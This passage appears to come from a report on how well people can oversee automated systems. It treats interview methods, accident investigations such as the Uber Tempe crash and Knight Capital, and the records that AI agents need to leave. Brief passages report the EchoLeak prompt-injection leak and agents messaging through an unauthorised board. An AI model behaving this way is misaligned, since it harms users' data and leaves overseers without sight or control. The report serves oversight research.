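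Participants who did not mention the agent were not necessarily hiding anything. People persuaded by an argument normally give it as their reason without saying where it came from. Herdagdelen and colleagues could not tell whether participants had been persuaded or had just gone along with the agent.

The experiment also doesn't show that these experts would have accepted a mistake, because both options were always reasonable. The agent's influence on the final recommendation was less certain. Randomising which recommendation it favoured made a difference of only around 20 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. However, its preferences on the four earlier decisions may have mattered more. From those preferences alone, the researchers could predict 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% if they had always guessed the more common one.

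Interviews about oversight are therefore better evidence of what overseers did than of why they did it. An overseer who says "I approved the deletion" is reporting what happened, which people in this experiment mostly got right. If the overseer adds "because the backup was recent", that is a claim about a cause, and they may have no reliable way of knowing whether it is true.

People's admissions of carelessness are more credible than their claims to have been careful. A developer has little reason to falsely say that he ignores most of what an agent does, but he might well exaggerate how closely he reads its code.

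### Memory, coding and repeat interviews

Herdagdelen and colleagues tested people's memory soon after the task, but an interviewer using the critical decision method may ask about something that happened months ago, and the person usually knows how it ended. Suppose an engineer approved a command that deleted 48,000 customers' accounts. In an interview three months later, the engineer may sincerely remember that the command looked odd at the time, because it looks odd now. The analyst would then record that the screen provided a warning and the engineer ignored it. If the warning was visible only in hindsight, the analyst has wrongly blamed the engineer's carelessness when the oversight job was infeasible.

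An engineer who feels guilty may make the opposite mistake and remember having less time or information than they really had. Even a vivid and confident account may be wrong, since people can be confident about details they have reconstructed.

Once the interviews are over, somebody has to sort hundreds of remarks into categories, and another researcher might sort them differently. To check this, two people can code the same transcripts independently and compare the results. The plain percentage of agreement can be misleading when one category is much more common than the others. Imagine two coders who each label 87% of naval officers' exchanges as matching and the rest as something else, but do so at random. They would still agree on

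0.87 × 0.87 + 0.13 × 0.13 = 77% of the exchanges.

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. If the coders agreed on 90% of the exchanges, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.77) / (1 − 0.77), or about 0.56, which is only slightly more than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

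The interview studies handled interpretation in other ways. Hepenstal and colleagues had a single researcher code everything, then asked each analyst to check the diagram of their own account. This can catch misunderstandings, but an analyst who gave a mistaken reason in the interview would probably approve a diagram that contained it. In Dhanorkar and colleagues' study, one researcher did the first two rounds of coding, a second joined for the last, and they resolved differences by discussion. Faas and colleagues had three coders, one of whom had not run any of the workshops. Their method draws on researchers' own perspectives, so they did not aim for identical coding.

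Interviewing someone about the same incident again a few weeks later shows whether their account is stable. If the order of events or the crucial cue changes, the analyst should not base a finding on it. But a consistent account can still be false. The estate agents might have denied just as firmly a month later that the listing price influenced them.

### What a small sample can show

The interview studies and workshops involved 17, 12 and 6 people. Even samples this small can reveal problems. If one engineer points out that the approval screen does not show how many accounts a command will delete, anyone can confirm it by looking at the screen, and no further interviews are needed. Small samples are much worse at ruling a problem out, because the people who have it may not be among those interviewed.

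If one overseer in ten uses a dangerous shortcut, the chance that a random sample of n overseers includes nobody who uses it is 0.9^n.

| People interviewed | Chance that none of them uses the shortcut |
|---|---|
| 6 | 53% |
| 12 | 28% |
| 17 | 17% |
| 30 | 4% |

The real chance of missing the shortcut is higher, because people who use it may not mention it. Volunteers may also be unusual. Dhanorkar and colleagues recruited through professional contacts and found that confidentiality agreements made developers at other companies reluctant to take part, so the people with the most sensitive problems may be missing from the study.

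Small samples also cannot show how common a habit is. Dhanorkar and colleagues identify five of the 17 developers as relying heavily on plans, but this does not mean that 29% of all developers do. The other 12 may have had the same habit without mentioning it. Finding out how many people share a habit requires a survey that asks everyone the same question, such as the survey of 203 developers described earlier.

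### Checking what people say

Interviewing several experts separately helps distinguish what the job requires from one person's preferences. If five engineers check the number of affected records and the sixth does not, the analyst can ask the sixth why. The sixth may be careless or may have a better method. But agreement among experts is weak evidence about causes, because people in the same profession may have the same blind spot. Most of the estate agents, for example, gave similar explanations that were wrong.

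Simulated cases avoid some of the problems of memory, because the analyst knows what was on the screen and can ask people to say what they are thinking as they work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) used this think-aloud method with 20 professionals whose knowledge of data science varied. They all used the same AI agent on a test that a large US company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more to the agent completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, though they finished less of the test.

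Because everyone had the same task and tool, the study gives a clearer view of expertise than interviews about 20 different jobs could. It does not prove that delegating caused the invalid solutions, because people who knew less may have delegated more and might have made mistakes anyway. Thinking aloud takes time and may make people more careful than usual, so an analyst should not use the same session to measure how long a review takes.

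Analysts can also use simulations to test a stated reason directly. If reviewers say they approve deletions because the backup is recent, the analyst can give some of them a request with a recent backup and others the same request with an old one. If both groups approve equally often, the backup's age was probably not the reason. Herdagdelen and colleagues used this logic when they randomised the agent's preferences, and they found an influence that hardly anyone had mentioned.

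For real incidents, the analyst can compare the reviewer's account with logs, which can show when a warning appeared, whether the reviewer opened the list of affected files, and how many seconds passed before approval. The analyst should record the reviewer's account before they go through the log together, because seeing the log may change what the reviewer remembers. If the reviewer remembers checking the files but the log shows that nobody opened them, the analyst should trust the log unless the files were also visible somewhere else.

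The log needs to come from the computer system itself rather than from the agent's own summary, which is likely to include few of the agent's actions. Even a complete log cannot show whether a reviewer who opened the right file understood it, so the analyst still has to ask the reviewer what they saw and what they thought it meant.

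## How investigators decide whether a person could have intervened

After an accident, investigators can study oversight that failed in real work, often with much better records than an interviewer has. To decide whether the overseer could have intervened, they can work through six steps:

1. Secure the records before anyone deletes or changes them.
2. Rebuild the timeline.
3. Establish what the overseer could see at each moment.
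4. Compare the time available for an intervention with the time a person would need.
5. Ask whether a similar person in the same job would have done better.
6. Trace the design and management decisions that created these conditions.

Investigators use the first four steps to determine whether someone could have intervened on that occasion, and the last two to determine whether the organisation was justified in expecting an intervention.

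### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car with a safety driver behind the wheel killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning fault, spent twenty months on the case. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is detailed enough for readers to follow every step.

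The investigators had the car's log of what it detected and planned, video of the road and of the driver, and the log of a tablet that drivers used to report unusual events. The driver told them that her own phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet moments before the crash. But the tablet had recorded no input around that time, and a streaming service's records showed her account had been playing a television show for the whole trip.

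The table combines the car's log with the video of the driver.

| Seconds before impact | The car | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
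| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other" again and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back from braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Starts to steer |

Every time the classification changed, the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Its engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. They relied on the driver to deal with real emergencies, but the car did not alert the driver when the delay began.

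Nobody could have responded usefully to an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact, so the driver's job would have been infeasible if it had been to take over when the alarm sounded. But Uber had instructed the driver to watch the road and intervene without waiting for an alarm, with hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. Whether that job was feasible depends on when the driver could have seen the pedestrian.

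### What an attentive driver could have done

In the video from the car, the pedestrian becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. The car was then about 130 feet away, traveling at 44 mph, and needed about 70 feet to stop. A driver who first saw her at that point would have had less than a second to react. Someone who relied on the video might have concluded that the crash was unavoidable.

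But the video was misleading. NTSB investigators visited the road at the same time of night and found that people could see much more than the video showed. In a police test, an officer dressed like the pedestrian stood at the roadside with a bicycle while another officer drove the car towards her. The driver could see her from 637 feet away. The test shows that the pedestrian was visible, but not how soon an ordinary driver would have noticed her, because the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew that someone was there.

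The investigators allowed for the possibility that a driver would notice the pedestrian later than the car detected her, because the car was then still finishing a curve, where drivers tend to look along their own lane. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was about 243 feet from the point of collision and the pedestrian was entering the next lane. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that moment would have stopped in time.

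That estimate looks cautious. It seems to subtract the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time to impact, but a braking car covers only about half the distance it would have covered at full speed. A calculation based on distance gives

(243 − 70) feet / 65 feet per second = 2.7 seconds

Suppose an attentive driver would have needed 1.5 seconds to notice the pedestrian, decide to brake and press the pedal. That driver would have had 0.4 seconds to spare on the NTSB's figure and 1.2 seconds on the distance-based one. A driver who needed 2.5 seconds would have been too late to avoid the crash on the NTSB's figure, but could still have slowed the car before hitting the pedestrian. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

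### A distracted driver in a job that invited distraction

The driver had not been attentive. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

Her background gave no sign that she was unusually unsuited to the job. She had completed at least three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber had given her an award for her performance a few months earlier. The NTSB ruled out fatigue and inexperience as factors.

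Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car: a driver who watched the road and a second person who recorded unusual events on a laptop. After introducing a tablet that made recording easier, the company gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more cars. The NTSB points out that the second person could also spot hazards and had reminded the driver to pay attention. A driver working alone occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

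Uber also had a camera pointed at each driver, but supervisors rarely checked the video, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 drivers breaking its ban on phones. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever looked at this driver's video.

The driver's distraction explains why she did not prevent this death when an attentive person probably could have. But the job itself made distraction more likely, which raises doubt about whether Uber could rely on having an attentive person in the seat on every trip. It can therefore be feasible for a person to intervene in one emergency even if people can't do the job reliably overall.

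The evidence from Tempe does not establish that the job was infeasible. Almost anyone can refrain from watching television, and the operator's account had started streaming a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so her attention had not simply drifted during a long period of monitoring. But a fair replacement would also need to have driven dozens of uneventful trips with little supervision. The 18 other cases show that she was not the only driver who used a phone, but not how common it was, because Uber could not document how many videos it had checked. If supervisors had found 18 offenders in 100 randomly chosen videos, almost any workforce might have developed the habit, whereas 18 in 10,000 would mean that most drivers were probably resisting it. The best evidence would have been a random sample of video from the other drivers, including how often those not using phones looked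 away from the road.

When Uber resumed testing, it went back to two people per car and installed a system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. If drivers stay attentive under these conditions, the earlier problem was how Uber had organised the job. The NTSB welcomed the changes but did not test whether they worked.

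The investigators also looked at the Volvo's built-in emergency braking, which Uber had switched off in self-driving mode, partly because the Volvo's radar might interfere with Uber's. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and found that its system would have avoided a collision in 17 and cut the speed of impact to below 10 mph in the rest. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse. Even so, switching it off made Uber more dependent on the driver to prevent a collision.

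### Three methods for recording causes

Investigators often use a formal method to organise what they find. The safety researcher Dekker (2017) contrasts an old view of human error as the conclusion of an investigation with a newer view of it as the starting point. The methods below all encourage the newer approach by making analysts look beyond the person at the controls.

| Method | What the analyst records | How the analyst might record Uber's rare video checks |
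|---|---|---|
| AcciMap (accident map) | Each contributing factor, placed at a level from government down to equipment, with arrows showing what influenced what | A factor at management level, with an arrow to the driver's use of a phone |
| CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) | Who controls whom, what information comes back to them, and where either link failed | Supervisors received too little information about what drivers were doing |
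| HFACS (Human Factors Analysis and Classification System) | Each factor, sorted into categories under unsafe acts, preconditions for unsafe acts, unsafe supervision or organisational influences | Unsafe supervision |

CAST is based on STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats accidents as failures of control. It is probably the most useful of the three for studying oversight, because the analyst records a missing warning as missing information. HFACS makes it easy to count causes across many accidents, but an analyst can put "failed to monitor the road" under unsafe acts without checking whether anyone could have monitored it well enough. With any of these methods, the investigator still needs the timeline and the time margin to judge whether a person could have intervened.

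### How often analysts agree

If two competent analysts use the same method on the same accident and reach different conclusions, at least one has missed something or included something that does not belong. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) used the Tempe crash to measure how consistent such analyses are. Thirty people who worked in safety or human factors learned AcciMap, CAST and a newer method, and had an hour to apply each one. They repeated the analyses four weeks later.

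The table shows how much the answers overlapped. The first column of figures gives averages for all 30 analysts, each compared with their own earlier work. The second gives medians for comparisons among ten experienced analysts.

| Task | Same analyst, four weeks apart | Different analysts |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap: place factors at levels | 76% | 57% |
| AcciMap: draw links between factors | 36% | 27% |
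| CAST: match factors to controls or feedback | 66% | 61% |
| CAST: classify the failures | 43% | 56% |

With both tasks combined, the median overlap between analysts was 57% for CAST and 42% for AcciMap. No task reached the 80% that the researchers considered acceptable. CAST may have had an advantage because analysts using it received a finished diagram of who controlled whom and had only 17 factors to place, compared with 37 for AcciMap.

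The weakest result was for the causal links in AcciMap, and it matters most for oversight. An example of such a link is "Uber removed the second person, so the driver paid less attention." Analysts agreed with one another on only about a quarter of these links, even though the researchers had given them the list of factors. Most participants were new to the methods and had far less time than a real investigation team, so professionals might agree more often. But professionals also have to find the factors themselves, which gives them more room to disagree.

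Studies suggest that an investigation's findings depend partly on the method and the analysts. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* describes a comparison of four published analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol. The causes identified overlapped by 65% between the two analyses that used STAMP and by 38% between the two that used AcciMap. The overlap between a STAMP analysis and an AcciMap analysis was as low as 8%. In another study, three teams analysed the same healthcare case with AcciMap and drew 15, 21 and 31 links between factors. They agreed more about factors close to the frontline work than about organisational ones.

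Agreement between analysts doesn't guarantee accuracy. In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues compared trained practitioners' analyses with experts' and found that they matched only weakly to moderately.

Some figures for HFACS look better. Coders who applied it to accidents in Oman's air force agreed on 65% to 100% of cases, depending on the category. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was above 0.40 in 14 of the categories. Ergai, Cohen and colleagues ran a larger test in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, asking 125 safety professionals to sort 95 causes from real accidents. Like the Tempe study, it gave people the causes, so it could not show whether they would have found the same causes themselves.

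Two analysts should therefore work separately before comparing their results. They should recheck the evidence for each cause that only one of them found, because simply merging their lists would combine their mistakes. They should also report any disagreement they cannot resolve. If they agree on the timeline but disagree about the influence of management, readers can rely on the finding that someone had time to intervene but should be less certain about why nobody did.

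### Hindsight, method and blame

Investigators know how the incident ended, and this affects their judgement even when they try to set it aside. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people read about an event and estimated how likely various outcomes had been. Those who had been told an outcome, whether true or invented, judged it more likely than those who had not. Being told also changed which facts they considered relevant. They were largely unaware of the effect and overestimated what they would have known without being told.

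NTSB board member Bruce Landsberg wrote in a statement attached to the agency's report that the Tempe crash "was predictable and avoidable". Hindsight may have made it look more predictable than it was, but some of the evidence predates the crash. Uber trained its drivers to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks, and it had already caught other drivers using phones. A claim that someone should have foreseen an accident is much stronger when documents from before the accident support it.

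In later work with Paul Slovic, Fischhoff found that the bias was weaker when people had to explain how the opposite outcome could have happened. An investigator can do the same by writing down why each warning might have seemed harmless at the time. Asking people who do not know the outcome is a stronger safeguard. If a reviewer approved a command that deleted customers' accounts, the investigator can show the same screen to other reviewers, mixed with screens from harmless requests. If they also approve it, the danger was probably less obvious than it now appears.

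The investigation method also affects the findings. Reiman and Rollenhagen cite the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's phrase "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find". Hollnagel and two colleagues examined eight investigation manuals in 2009 and found that the causes investigators identify reflect the assumptions in their manual about how accidents happen. Those causes then tend to become the list of things to fix. An investigator whose form has boxes for training and rule-breaking, but none for staffing, may recommend more training without asking why the driver was alone.

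One remedy is to use a second method with different assumptions. Sweden's nuclear inspectorate wanted to know how the method the industry had used since the 1990s compared with others, so Hollnagel and Speziali (2008) surveyed the alternatives in *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods*. Investigators can also list what they did not examine and why. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, notes that many things can limit an investigation even when the people in charge promise "to leave no stone unturned".

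Investigators may also put too much blame on whoever was closest to the accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines this in accidents involving complex automated systems and in media coverage of them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers who work in industry, Elish argues that a human operator can absorb blame in the same way, but this protects the technology at the operator's expense.

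The Tempe crash fits this description in part. Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Someone who read only the probable cause would learn little about the job she had been doing. But she had broken a rule she could have followed, so she was not blamed for something outside her control.

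An investigator can avoid blaming only the nearest person by asking what each person whose decision mattered knew, what they could have done and how long they had. The driver had a few seconds to prevent the death, while the managers who had removed the second crew member had about five months to reconsider.

### Records that AI agents need to leave

The Tempe investigators could reconstruct what happened because the car had recorded its own operation and its driver. An AI agent leaves comparable evidence only if someone has set it up to keep records. The table lists records that would let an investigator follow the same steps.

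| What the investigator needs to know | Evidence in Tempe | Equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the system did | Log of detections and plans | Every action, with its exact details, result and time |
| What the overseer could see | Sight tests at the scene | The approval screen exactly as it appeared |
| What the overseer was doing | Video of the driver, tablet log and phone records | When the overseer opened the request, what they looked at, when they decided and what else was waiting |
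| When it became too late | Braking tests | When the action became irreversible, and how long a stop command takes to work |
| Whether others would have done better | Phone violations by other drivers | Other reviewers' decisions on similar requests |
| Which earlier decisions mattered | Company policies and staffing changes | Past versions of the instructions, permissions and approval rules |

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) says investigators need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system, and information about the tools the agent used. The logs should cover each component separately, including the scaffolding, which is the code that passes information between the model, its tools and the user. With separate logs, an investigator can tell whether the reviewer ignored a warning from the agent, the software never displayed it on the approval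 screen, or the agent never gave one.

Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for a genuine request or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway, and they would need the logs to find out. The user's role is clearer, because the attack needs no action from the user and so gives them nothing to approve or refuse.

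Most of their list is about the agent, so a company that wants to investigate oversight also has to record what the human reviewer saw and did. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) calls for a single chain of records from the user's request through the agent's tool calls to the human approval and the final action. Even that may not be enough if the approval entry reads only "approved by reviewer, 14:03". The investigator needs to know what was on the screen at 14:03, including anything the reviewer had to scroll or click to see. If the company has since redesigned the screen, investigators can't go back and examine it the way the investigators in Tempe went back to the road.

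The agent's stated reasoning is also worth keeping. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out that an agent's intentions often appear there before it acts. Investigators can use this to find the earliest moment when an overseer reading along could have noticed a problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers also record the plans an agent rejected. But Ezell and colleagues caution that the written reasoning does not always match how the model reached its decision. The reasoning also counts as a warning only if the overseer could see it at the time.

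Investigators must be able to trust the records. *NovaFabric* (2026), which documents a recording tool for agents, notes that an altered log can look exactly like a genuine one. The tool therefore seals its records cryptographically so that later changes can be detected. It also aims to capture what crossed the network, not just what the agent's own software logged. This is useful because agents may communicate through channels that nobody authorised. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), about 1,200 agents in an incident at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, which a log of approved channels would have missed.

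Companies also have to keep the records for long enough. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. If an agent deletes a customer's account and the customer does not try to log in for two months, a 30-day log will be gone before anyone knows there is something to investigate. Some business customers have agreements that the provider will store nothing. Longer storage reduces privacy, because logs can contain personal information and a detailed record of an overseer's attention is a form of surveillance. Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies set a default period, extend it when an incident needs investigation, and keep logs longer for risky uses such as financial decisions.

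The law already requires some of this. Under Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must record events automatically, as *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes. That paper presents a tamper-evident recorder but tests it mostly on artificial workloads and simulated failures, using questions the researchers wrote themselves. A company can test its own records more realistically by planting a harmless fault, letting the agent and reviewer work as usual, and giving the records to someone who was not there. If that person cannot work out what the reviewer saw and how long the reviewer had to act, the company could not do so after a real accident either.

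## What incident investigations have found

The Tempe crash is one of many cases in which a person failed to stop a machine in time. The six cases below point to different limits on human oversight. Some of the machines used AI and others were older automation that followed fixed rules, but the overseer's job was much the same.

| Case | Was it AI? | What made the overseer's job hard | Time available |
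|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2019 | No | Several alarms with one hidden cause | Minutes, with a new disturbance every few seconds |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | No | Finding the fault in a very fast system | 45 minutes |
| Ford BlueCruise, 2024 | Partly: it recognises vehicles from camera and radar data | Watching the road while the car drove itself | About 12 seconds in one crash, 5 or less in the other |
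| Patriot missiles, 2003 | No | Doubting the machine's label for a target | About a minute in one case |
| Minab school strike, 2026 | Yes | Reportedly, out-of-date target information | Not established |
| Medicare portal breach, 2026 | Yes | Not established | Not established |

### Boeing 737 MAX: many alarms, one cause

Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX airliners with a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. On both flights the left sensor gave a false reading, about 20° above the right one on the Lion Air flight and 59° on the Ethiopian flight.

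The pilots faced several symptoms. The captain's control column shook, which normally warns of a stall. The airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. Once the crew had retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down, and they had to pull harder to keep climbing. They could reverse each push with a switch on the control wheel, but MCAS pushed again five seconds later. On the Lion Air flight it did so more than 20 times in six minutes while the crew tried to work out what was wrong, and they did not fully counter the last few pushes.

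A more lasting remedy was to flip two switches that disconnect the motor moving the stabiliser, the tail surface that MCAS controlled. The Ethiopian crew discussed these switches and apparently used them after the second push. But the aircraft was still out of balance, so they had to keep pulling to hold it level. The flight data suggest that the motor was on again about 32 seconds before impact. MCAS then pushed the nose down once more.

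*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (NTSB, 2019) compares these events with what Boeing had expected. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted push, counter it immediately and follow a memorised procedure, so it rated the hazard "major", two levels below "catastrophic". When pilots tried the failure in a simulator, Boeing simulated only the movement of the stabiliser. It left out the sensor fault, so the column did not shake and the instruments did not disagree. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses.

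The job was possible, however. On the flight just before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same sensor fault in the same aircraft. The captain noticed the automatic movement and turned off the motor. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he turned it off again. The crew worked through three checklists and adjusted the stabiliser by hand until they landed.

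One crew in three therefore dealt with the failure, which suggests that the job was feasible but that crews could not be relied on to do it. Three crews are far too few to estimate a success rate, and their situations differed, with a much larger false reading on the Ethiopian flight. Before that flight, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had issued an expanded procedure that told pilots to leave the motor off, so a written instruction may not be enough in such an emergency.

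How well a competent crew should have coped is still debatable. The NTSB relied on preliminary accident reports, and its chairman stressed that it had not analysed the accident pilots' actions, according to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*. The NTSB's evidence is strongest against Boeing's test. A company testing whether reviewers can stop an AI agent would make the same mistake if it showed them one clear warning when the real fault would set off five unclear ones.

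### Knight Capital: stopping a system without understanding it

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, had much longer to intervene. On 1 August 2012, its order-routing software made more than 4 million unwanted trades in about 45 minutes, and the company lost over $460 million. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to an ordinary installation error.

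A technician had copied new code to seven of eight servers. On the eighth, some orders activated a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function had once counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function, which now kept sending orders indefinitely.

Nobody could have individually checked about 1,500 trades a second. Staff could only notice the problem and stop the system. Starting at 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Power Peg was the name of the old function. The SEC describes the emails as a chance to find and fix the fault in advance, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The emails may look more useful in hindsight than they were. Whether they would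 have stood out depends on how many harmless messages the same people received on a normal morning.

After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts and did not show the account's $2 million limit, which staff had to know already. The screen also lagged during heavy trading. Because the account held trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the trades had come from.

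Engineers looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

Knight's staff tried to repair the system, which required finding the fault. Stopping it would have been easier, because they only needed to know that something was wrong. If someone had taken three minutes to confirm that the account was far over its limit and two more to disconnect the router, the unwanted trading would have lasted 5 minutes instead of 45. The SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Staff could probably have stopped the trading in time, even if diagnosing the fault that quickly was infeasible.

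Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so this account was never tested at trial. The SEC was also deciding whether the company had adequate controls, not whether a particular employee could have acted sooner.

### Ford BlueCruise: looking away and looking through

The NTSB (2026) investigated two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, a Ford system that steers and controls speed on certain highways while the driver watches the road. The driver may take both hands off the wheel. In each crash, a Ford hit stationary vehicles at night without the driver or the car braking.

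In February 2024, a Ford hit a Honda that had stopped in its lane in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was clearly visible from 1,300 feet away, or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. The Ford's driver-monitoring camera had warned him to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact. In the last five seconds he mostly looked at the navigation screen. The NTSB puts his total time looking at the road at no more than 0.4 seconds in one part of its report and about one second in another.

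A week later in Philadelphia, a Ford going about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone hit a stopped car, which struck another stopped car in front of it. The drivers of both stopped cars died. The Ford's driver would have had about five seconds to see the first car, or less if a vehicle ahead was blocking the view. That vehicle swerved around the stopped cars, but the Ford's recording began too late to show exactly when.

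The table estimates how much time an attentive driver would have had to spare. It assumes two seconds to react and hard braking on a dry road (0.7 g). In a simulator study, drivers who had looked away from the road for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of two seconds to respond.

| Crash | Clear view | Distance needed to stop | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio at 75 mph | 1,300 feet | 485 feet | 7.4 seconds |
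| Philadelphia at 71 mph | 524 feet | 449 feet | 0.7 seconds |
| Philadelphia at the 45 mph limit | 524 feet | 229 feet | 4.5 seconds |

The real margins were smaller, because a driver who can see a car at night does not immediately know that it has stopped. The NTSB nevertheless concluded that both drivers had enough opportunity to respond. It blamed the San Antonio crash on distraction caused by relying too much on the automation.

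Ford's monitoring did little to prevent that distraction. The system gave a warning after five continuous seconds of looking away, but a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. By glancing up just before each warning was due, a driver could keep their eyes off the road 96% of the time without getting a warning. The system classified the San Antonio driver as attentive during the last five seconds before the crash.

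Ford also relied on drivers to handle a hazard that its cruise control was designed to ignore. Above 65 mph, it did not slow down for stationary vehicles, because Ford worried that the system might mistake a sign or bridge for a car and brake unnecessarily. The owner's manual did not specifically mention this. Uber's engineers had made a similar choice in the Tempe case when they delayed braking to avoid false alarms.

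It is less certain that BlueCruise caused the distraction. The San Antonio driver told Ford that he had been "definitely paying attention to the road", and he declined to speak to the NTSB. People also look at navigation screens in ordinary cars. A woman driving ahead of him changed lanes in time to avoid the Honda, but her car had no cruise control. This shows that a driver could avoid the Honda, but not that people stay alert enough to do so when the car drives itself.

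The Philadelphia crash is even weaker evidence about sustained attention. The NTSB estimated the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice the legal limit of 0.08, and said that cannabis might have worsened the impairment. A fair replacement driver would have been sober and driving at the speed limit. According to Newsday, prosecutors charged the driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case had no trial date when the NTSB presented its findings in March 2026.

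That crash did expose a weakness in the monitoring. For all of the last five seconds, the camera recorded the driver as looking at the road, with high confidence, but a still image showed what looked like a phone in the driver's hand, between their face and the windscreen. An employer who tracks where reviewers look would have the same problem.

### Patriot: doubting the machine's label

Both Ford drivers could have recognised the danger by looking, but the crews of US Patriot missile batteries in the 2003 invasion of Iraq had to judge threats from a radar display. On 23 March, one battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Patriot software classified objects by how they moved, using rules that engineers had written. It labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation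 missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 a ballistic missile.

A British military inquiry found that the crew who fired at the Tornado had about a minute to decide. The display showed a missile heading for them. The battery had sent a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but had received no answer. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still in transit, which limited the crew's view of other air traffic. If the display was right, waiting could have killed them, so even a crew with some doubts had good reason to fire.

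The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. It found that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly, that crews knew too little about what else was in the air, and that operators had learned to trust largely automatic software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but the coalition made some 41,000 flights near about 60 Patriot units, which gave Patriot millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft. An error rate of one in a million would produce five false targets in five million opportunities, and few crews would ever have seen one before.

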